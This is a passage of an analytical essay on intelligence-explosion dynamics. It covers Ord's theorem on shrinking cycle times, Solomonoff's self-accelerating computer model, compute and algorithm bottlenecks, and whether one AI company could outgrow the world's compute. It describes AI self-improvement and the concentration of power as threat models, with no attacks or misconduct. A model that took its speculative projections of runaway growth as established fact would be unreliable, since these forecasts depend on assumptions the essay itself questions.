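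Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling only algorithm quality leaves capability unchanged, while doubling compute as well raises it fourfold, to 40,000. If AI researchers discovered better algorithms here, the company would have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from them.

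Researchers may have developed algorithms of this kind because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for ideas that work at their existing scale, as university labs with small budgets already do. Cunningham and colleagues consider this one way rapid self-improvement could still happen. Nobody knows how many such ideas exist, and an AI company with a growing budget has little reason to look for them.

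Dependence on scale could help the money loop, because new compute would also let a company get more from the algorithms it already had. Evidence of this dependence therefore supports a stronger link between spending and capability, even though it weakens the case for a sudden software explosion.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI does 90 percent of research tasks and people have to do the rest, the people can become the bottleneck. In the worst case, where no amount of work on one task can make up for too little on another, research could speed up at most tenfold, because people would already be spending all their time on the remaining 10 percent. Adding more AI would not speed it up further.

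Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli works out what "fast enough" means when compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In his model, AI progress has to keep reducing the share of tasks that only people can do, which he calls *capability*, and keep increasing the amount of research that AI gets out of each chip, which he calls *efficiency*. Rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. People hold up the work if AI doesn't gain new capabilities, and if it gains them without becoming more efficient, the same AI workforce has to spread itself over more and more tasks.

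Tadepalli gives each condition a return, like the return to research, that must exceed one for the condition to hold. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep growth from slowing.

The estimate for capability is less direct. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above one. But METR's tests are a poor sample of researchers' work. The return would be about 1.4 if a longer horizon automated much less work, at the low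 end of his range, or if research tasks could not substitute for one another at all. If both were true, it would be about 0.5, and the work left to people would limit the acceleration.

Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and the model leaves out compute for experiments. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws.

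This is also the condition that money can help meet. Tadepalli holds compute fixed because he expects an explosion to be too quick for new chips to matter. If the process took years, a company could get more AI researchers by buying chips as well as by making its software more efficient. Suppose doubling research effort makes AI only 1.87 times as efficient, which is too little on its own. If the doubling also brings in enough money for 15 percent more chips, the supply of AI researchers rises 2.15-fold, which is enough. But in his model, extra chips cannot replace the ability to do new tasks.

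Even if growth does speed up, the speedup may be temporary. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then AI can at most halve the total compute needed. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Better algorithms would then make AI better at finding algorithms, but it would improve more slowly at most of the work customers pay for. A company's research could therefore speed up for a time without its revenue growing any faster.

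## What happens when the cycles get shorter

The power-law growth equation can reach infinity at a definite date because it treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real loops advance in steps. A better training method doesn't speed up research until a model trained with it is in use, and a company can't spend the money from a sale on compute until the customer pays. Ord rebuilt the growth model with discrete steps and found that whether growth still reaches infinity at a definite date depends mostly on how long each step takes.

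Take steps of equal length first. Let *A*ₙ be capability after *n* trips round the loop, and let each trip add an amount that depends on the capability already reached:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *f*(*A*) is *A*². The continuous version of this rule becomes infinite after one unit of time. With steps one unit long, capability has only doubled by then. It then reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes 10 trillion on the sixth trip. This growth is faster than any exponential, but capability is finite at every date, however fast *f* grows, because only finitely many trips fit in before that date.

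A blow-up therefore needs infinitely many trips in a finite time. Ord's theorem states that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the cycle times, added together, have a finite sum, and
- the improvements, added together, have an infinite sum.

If the cycle times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum, capability passes every level before the total cycle time has elapsed. Both conditions are necessary. If the cycle times have an infinite sum, the loop completes only finitely many trips by any date, and if the improvements have a finite sum, capability stays below a ceiling however many trips the loop completes.

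Even if cycle times shrink towards zero, infinitely many trips round the loop may not fit into a finite time. If the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* years, the first million trips take 14.4 years, the first billion take 21.3, and the total grows without limit. But if the *n*th trip takes 1/2ⁿ years, the trips last six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Each takes half of what is left of the year, so infinitely many fit into one year.

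### Computers that speed up their own designers

Ord illustrates the theorem with an idea from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the research that makes computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes half a year. The total time approaches four years, at which point speed would become infinite. The gain is 2 in every cycle, so this would happen only because the cycles get shorter.

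The original version also included a budget. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, divided by the size of the human community alone. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1, and *R* is the yearly spending on AI researchers. An *R* of 1 would pay for AI equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper. The price of computing halves in four years with the human community alone, and in two years with a community twice as large.

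Solomonoff calculated that *c* would become infinite after 4.6 years if *R* is 1, after 11.1 years if it is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the later growth in *c* comes from cheaper computing. The model assumes a constant budget, so a loop that reinvested growing revenue would get there sooner.

He did not expect growth to become infinite, and took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down. He forecast that spending $10 million a year, at a time when $100 million would buy AI equal to the human community, would produce at least a hundredfold increase in about 11 years. In his equations *c* reaches 100 about six weeks before the infinite date, but by then the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks, with the cheaper machines going to work at once. Chip factories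 could not keep up that pace, so the model would fail well before the infinite date, and the forecast is in doubt too.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that growth is exponential if computing power rises in proportion to the world's knowledge, but becomes infinite in a finite time if computing power rises as the square of that knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that any exponent above one is enough in a continuous model. An exponent closer to one only delays the point at which growth becomes infinite, from 10 units of time for an exponent of 1.1 to 100 units for 1.01.

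The same reasoning applies to Solomonoff's loop. Its machines do not have to double in speed with each generation:

| Speed of the *n*th generation | Cycle times in years | Date of the blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| *n*² times the first | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.3 years |
| *n* times the first | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | Never |

The dividing line is just above the last row. Machines whose speed grows in proportion to *n* × log *n* are still slightly too slow, but those whose speed grows in proportion to *n* to the power 1.01 are fast enough.

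### Putting a floor under the cycle time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring cycle times arbitrarily close to zero. If no cycle of Solomonoff's loop can take less than three months, successive doublings of speed take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. At the end of year four, when speed would become infinite in the original loop, it is 32 times its starting value in this one. It then grows 16-fold a year.

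| Shortest possible cycle | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a millionfold | Pace once at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | – |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 4,096-fold a year |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years | 16-fold a year |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years | 2-fold a year |

Growth settles into an exponential here because each cycle still has a gain of 2. If the gain rose from cycle to cycle, growth would keep accelerating even after the cycle time reached its minimum. This happens in the model by Li and colleagues, where the logarithm of capability keeps doubling despite a fixed three-month delay. In either case, a minimum cycle time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it ends the acceleration only if the gain has stopped rising.

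### Why the doubling time is not enough

The doubling time mixes the gain with the cycle time, so two very different loops can have the same one:

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with a fixed cycle: length in months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loop with a fixed cycle: gain | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Loop with a fixed gain: length in months | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Loop with a fixed gain: gain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
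| Doubling time in months, both loops | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If the patterns continue, the loop with a fixed gain becomes infinite after six months. The other loop grows eightfold in that time and 32,768-fold in a year, but it never becomes infinite. Someone who recorded only the doubling time on each trip could not tell the two loops apart. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their cycle times, especially for the main training run and for later training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

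Rising monthly growth is just as ambiguous. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year and remains finite at every later date. The figures are even evidence against the power-law equation, in which the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up. Under that equation, a rate that doubles within a month would become infinite about a month later, before anyone could record a third month at 30 percent.

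Shorter cycles could produce the same figures. A loop that gains a third each cycle grows by 10 percent a month if a cycle takes three months, by 20 percent if it takes 1.6 months, and by 30 percent if it takes 1.1. If a cycle cannot take less than a month, growth cannot exceed 33 percent a month. An analyst who knew the cycle time would see this limit coming, but would probably extrapolate past it with only the growth rates.

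Even ideal data can take a long time to show acceleration. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the initial pace, and only has to decide whether the rate of improvements is constant or rises by a known amount each time. They use growth parameters from Chan and colleagues and a model with no delays, in which a blow-up is possible. If each improvement doubles capability, their formula implies that the observer needs about eight improvements to reach 95 percent reliability, and by then only about a tenth of the expected time to the blow-up is left. If each improvement adds 1 percent, the observer needs about 130, but 60 percent of the time remains. Outsiders who judge an AI company by its occasional big model releases are closer to the doubling case, with much worse data than this observer has.

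Ord goes further and argues that no measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about what happens later. An elasticity above one is still some evidence of continued acceleration. He also recommends asking whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far the cycle time could shrink.

### Which steps of the money loop could shrink

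One cycle of a feedback loop in AI development can take anywhere from seconds to decades. Ord's example of a fast loop is an agent that rewrites the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the most advanced chips, is at the slow end. The fastest loops improve only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the rest improves too.

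In the money loop, training is the long step that software could shorten most directly. A developer that doubles the efficiency of training can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, as long as it can divide the work among enough chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the effect on a loop in which AI does all the research. Software efficiency would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double if no retraining were needed, and six times if it were, with five doublings speeding up research and one halving the training time. Progress would still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20 percent longer.

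Retraining delays progress more if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In Forethought's simple simulation, capability becomes infinite after about 16 months if the first training run takes 100 days, compared with 5 months if new models need no retraining. If the first run takes 30 days, the process takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, instead of three times as long.

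Those infinities require training times to shrink towards zero, which the limits of software would probably prevent. At six doublings for every halving of training time, cutting a 100-day run to one day takes about 40 doublings, a trillion-fold improvement in software. If software can improve only a millionfold, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, training would still take about 10 days. At the high end, it would take about five hours. A company could go faster by using more of its efficiency gains for speed, but its models would then improve less. It could also avoid some retraining, since Chan and colleagues note that developers can improve an existing model repeatedly after its initial training, though it is unclear how far that can go.

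The later steps depend more on other people. AI could help customers build products around a new model in days instead of months, and an AI agent that buys computing services might switch suppliers within minutes. But a bank or hospital would probably still want to see a system work for a while before relying on it. Payment can already be instant when customers prepay. Otherwise, the timing depends on contracts, so strong bargaining power may shorten this step more than better software would.

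Manufacturing and construction are the hardest steps to speed up. AI might design a data centre and prepare its permit applications in a day, but builders still have to pour concrete, and the utility has to connect the power. Robots could speed up the building, but factories also need time to make new robots.

Suppose a company has a gain of 2 and a 24-month cycle: three months to train a model, three to sell its output and collect the money, and 18 to wait for a data centre to be built. If AI cuts training time to almost nothing, the cycle falls to 21 months. If sales and payment also become instant, it falls to 18. With a gain of 2, the doubling time equals the cycle time, so removing every delay except construction shortens it by only a quarter.

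The same improvements would matter far more to a company that can rent its compute immediately. Its cycle starts at six months, and instant training would halve it to three. But renters can expand quickly only while other users give up chips or new ones arrive. A company that started with 1 percent of the world's AI chips and doubled its share every three months would have them all in less than two years. The money loop could therefore accelerate for a while on existing chips and then slow to the pace of construction, even if the company's software kept improving.

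### Ord's phases

Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion with a minimum cycle time might unfold. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the research, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once cycles reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again at a much faster pace set by machines, provided that each cycle still brings the same proportional gain. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

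Solomonoff's loop with a three-month floor passes through all four phases. Under human researchers, the cost of computing halves every four years. In the acceleration phase, the cycle falls from 24 months to three over three and a half years. If the ceiling is a millionfold improvement, exponential growth at machine pace can then last at most about four years, and the slowdown near the ceiling would begin before those years are over.

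The phases depend on which limit comes first. If capability levels off while cycles are still getting shorter, there will be no steady machine pace. Ord lists several possible ceilings well below the best intelligence that physics allows, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Customer demand or electricity supply could also limit a company's money loop while its models are still improving.

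### Does it matter if nothing becomes infinite?

Modellers rarely expect a literal infinity. Chan and colleagues call it impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. Li and colleagues recall a famous precedent from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted, a month before that date, that the population was still finite. If the curve must bend, why does it matter whether the equation behind it reaches infinity in finite time?

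A floor on cycle time may not matter over a limited range. Solomonoff's loop is identical with and without the three-month floor until month 45, when speed has grown 16-fold, so a forecaster who cares only about that much growth can ignore Ord's theorem. After month 45, the floor delays a 1,000-fold improvement by 15 months and a millionfold one by almost four years.

Ranking loops by whether they blow up, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time, can put a less dangerous loop above a more dangerous one. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, the *n*th trip around the loop takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. If capability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. These four trips take about two years and one month, but the loop never blows up. In the second, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01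 years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This loop blows up after about 101 years, but capability rises by only about 516 in the first 100.

Ord accepts that his classification describes behaviour in the limit. He hopes, but cannot guarantee, that it is useful for real loops that never reach that limit. An accelerating curve can still describe a loop well if it fits many orders of magnitude of improvement, even if that improvement takes only a short time.

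His more practical answer is that the minimum cycle time may end the acceleration long before capability reaches its ceiling. In a model that has only a ceiling, growth keeps speeding up until shortly before it levels off. The theorem is most useful here as a reason to find out which step of the loop will stop getting shorter first. It does not give the minimum cycle time, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the result. In the table of floors, a minimum of one year instead of three months adds more than 13 years to the time for a millionfold improvement.

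Another advantage of the classification is that it depends less on how people measure capability. If a score rises exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the same progress can look explosive or steady. But if a score becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too. Some measures can become infinite harmlessly, though dollars and chips cannot. For example, an agent that never fails has an infinite time horizon on METR's tests, which would mean only that it can do every task of that kind.

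Slower kinds of growth can also be dangerous. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast and then brings no further acceleration, so each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

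## Judging whether one loop can outgrow the others

A company that doubles its compute every year gains no ground on rivals that do the same. Fast growth brings power over others only if it is faster than theirs. If one loop multiplies its compute by *a* each year and another by *b*, then after *t* years

ratio = starting ratio × (*a* ÷ *b*)ᵗ

The ratio of two quantities grows at the difference between their growth rates, measured in doublings per year. A quantity that grows tenfold a year doubles 3.3 times in that year, and one that grows 2.5-fold doubles 1.3 times, so the ratio between them doubles twice a year.

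Suppose an actor has 1 percent of the world's compute and grows tenfold a year, while everyone else's compute grows 2.5-fold. It starts with one chip for every 99 that others have, and this ratio quadruples each year. Its share is 4 percent after one year, 14 percent after two and 39 percent after three. It reaches half when 4ᵗ = 99, after about 3.3 years. If the others grow faster, it takes longer:

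| Yearly growth of everyone else's compute | Time for the actor to reach half |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.3 years |
| 4-fold | 5.0 years |
| 5-fold | 6.6 years |
| 8-fold | 21 years |
| 10-fold | Never |

Rivals can also copy the actor's methods. If their growth rate matches the actor's after one year, the actor's share stays at 4 percent.

If the loop elasticity is above one, the larger of two otherwise identical loops grows faster, so its lead can widen even without better methods. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this to countries. It models output at time *t* as *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth. If two economies follow this curve and start with 55 and 45 percent of world output, the larger one's share rises to 59 percent once its output has doubled, 76 percent once it has grown tenfold and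 96 percent once it has grown a hundredfold.

But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which Forethought thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

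Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a single company will outgrow the rest of the world. In its example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI has $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its capital every month. If it doubled its capital once a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew.

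### The ceiling on a growing share

The actor that starts with 1 percent can keep growing tenfold a year only if chipmakers produce everything it can pay for. In the year before it reaches half, the world's total compute would have to grow fourfold. If the total can grow only 2.5-fold a year, the actor can still grow tenfold a year for a while by buying compute that others would have used. It would hold half of the total after 2.8 years and all of it after 3.3, and could then grow no faster than the total. In general, an actor with a share *s* of the world's compute can outgrow the total by a factor of at most 1 ÷ *s*.

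Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The last two columns below assume that the world had 16 million H100-equivalents in operation:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share of world | Most it could outgrow the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 10-fold |
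| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 13-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 16-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 26-fold |

Together they used about 38 percent. The rest ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate continues, total computing power will eventually grow just as fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in total computing power at 2.6-fold. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, so its share of the total was rising.

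No company can keep expanding its compute much faster than the world total indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five. By the fifth year, they would have to take about 95 percent of new compute. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would hold all of it after about three and a half years.

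Once they did, they could keep quadrupling only if world production quadrupled too. If each dollar continued to buy 49 percent more performance every year, spending on AI infrastructure would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

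Before reaching the ceiling, a company can expand by taking over existing chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved Colossus 1's computing power, about 300,000 H100-equivalents or 2 percent of the world's working total at the end of 2025, from one leading developer to another.

Such deals require a willing owner. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, some of it from Google, which competes with them. A cloud company that feared a customer was pulling ahead could refuse to rent it more compute.

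### Could one project outgrow the world economy?

A project that improved its software fast enough might outgrow everyone else without buying many chips. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps the main improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving them. The team lost most of its funding in the early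 1970s and broke up.

Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. He expected information leaks to keep any one competitor from getting far ahead. In his view, the transitions to farming and industry had less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information about them spread more easily.

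Yudkowsky replied that how quickly a competitor turns its output into an input to its next improvement matters a great deal, and that this helps explain why Engelbart failed where human brains had succeeded. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers work but could not create more programmers or smarter ones, whereas an AI that improves AI could do both.

In later work, Yudkowsky argued that the rest of the world is a weaker competitor than its size suggests. Most people are not scientists, scientists spend years in school, and they can share ideas only through speech and writing. His example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the example is weakened because Kasparov could read the team's online discussions. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as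 much effective computing power as humanity was applying to the relevant research.

This comparison leaves out the other AI projects. A leading company today has competitors with AI systems nearly as good as its own. In September 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's scored 164. If tenfold more training compute adds 15 points, the two-point gap is equivalent to about 36 percent more compute. Models that anyone can download were only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. So far, knowledge has spread much as Hanson expected.

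However, both his historical examples and this recent evidence come from a time when people did most of the research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the work, because no person would know the most important secrets. A lag of a few months would also matter more if progress sped up, and a leader far more capable than its rivals might keep its secrets better.

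Hanson restated his case in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He argued that very sudden advances, advances that improve many abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But they may not be independent, since an AI that could improve itself might improve many abilities very suddenly. If very sudden advances always improved many abilities, the chance would be one in a hundred.

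### Improving oneself or trading with others

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman points out that a project can outgrow the world economy only if self-improvement is its *fastest* way to progress. If it could progress faster by selling its work and buying what it needs, its growth would remain tied to that of its customers and suppliers.

In Hoffman's model, an AI divides its effort between improving its own software, *S*, and earning money for hardware, *H*. Its intelligence depends on

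*S*^*α* × *H*^*β*

where *α* and *β* measure how much software and hardware each contribute. The best share of effort to spend on software is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). If the two exponents are equal, the AI should spend half its effort earning money. This share stays the same if hardware becomes cheaper or the AI's work becomes more valuable.

In the version where intelligence equals this expression, growth accelerates if *α* + *β* is above one. If both exponents are 0.6, a project that trades accelerates, because they add up to 1.2. If it cuts itself off and its hardware stays fixed, only the software exponent, *α*, counts, and growth slows. A secretive project could therefore lose the acceleration that was expected to let it win. But if *α* is 1.2, the project can accelerate without trading, and the case for a single winner is much stronger.

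Investors can change how the project divides its effort. In the model, money can buy hardware but not better algorithms. If the exponents are equal and outside funding supplies at least half the project's resources, the AI can spend all its effort on its own software while investors pay for the chips. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a project might not have to fund itself, though such a project would depend on its investors.

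Hoffman assumes that the project's own purchases do not affect the price of hardware. This is reasonable for a project with 1 percent of the world's compute, but one with half of it would push prices up and gain less from trade. Trade also becomes less useful to a leader if its customers learn from what it sells. If projects license their algorithms to one another, anyone with enough money can build a leading system, so a single winner is unlikely. When a company trying to pull ahead sells access to its best model, it also helps its rivals, which offsets some of what it gains from the sale.

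### Signs that a loop is pulling away

The most direct sign that one loop is outgrowing the others is a rising share of the world's compute. Comparing a company only with its closest rival can mislead, because both may be gaining on everyone else. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68 percent as much compute as OpenAI. If their compute grew at the same rates as their spending, Anthropic would catch up in the spring of 2027, but both companies would have increased their share of the world's compute, which is growing 2.5-fold a year.

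Shares are hard to measure precisely. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is 75 percent above the bottom. A company whose yearly growth factor is a third larger than the world's raises its share by only a third in a year, which is less than the width of that range. The trend is more reliable than the level if each year's estimate has similar errors.

A rising share might also come from investors' money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs plan infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. Self-financed growth above the market's would be stronger evidence. To match 2.5-fold annual growth in compute when each dollar buys 49 percent more compute every year, a company must multiply its spending by 1.68 a year, which requires a gain of 1.14 a quarter. If compute prices do not fall, it needs 1.26. Anthropic's same-quarter gain,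 excluding share-based pay and donations, is 1.25, which is above 1.14 and just below 1.26. Its gain based on full reported expenses is 0.94, below both thresholds.

A shorter cycle is another sign that a loop can outgrow its rivals, provided it gains at least as much per cycle. If two companies both gain 50 percent per cycle, and one takes six months while the other takes nine, the faster company doubles its size relative to the slower one every 2.6 years. The slower company would need to gain 84 percent per cycle to keep up.

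A change in cycle time can give earlier warning than a change in share. If the faster company cut its cycle from six months to three without reducing its gain, its yearly growth would rise from 2.25-fold, below the market's, to fivefold. Anyone who saw only annual estimates of its share might not notice for a year, and by then its share would have doubled if it started small.
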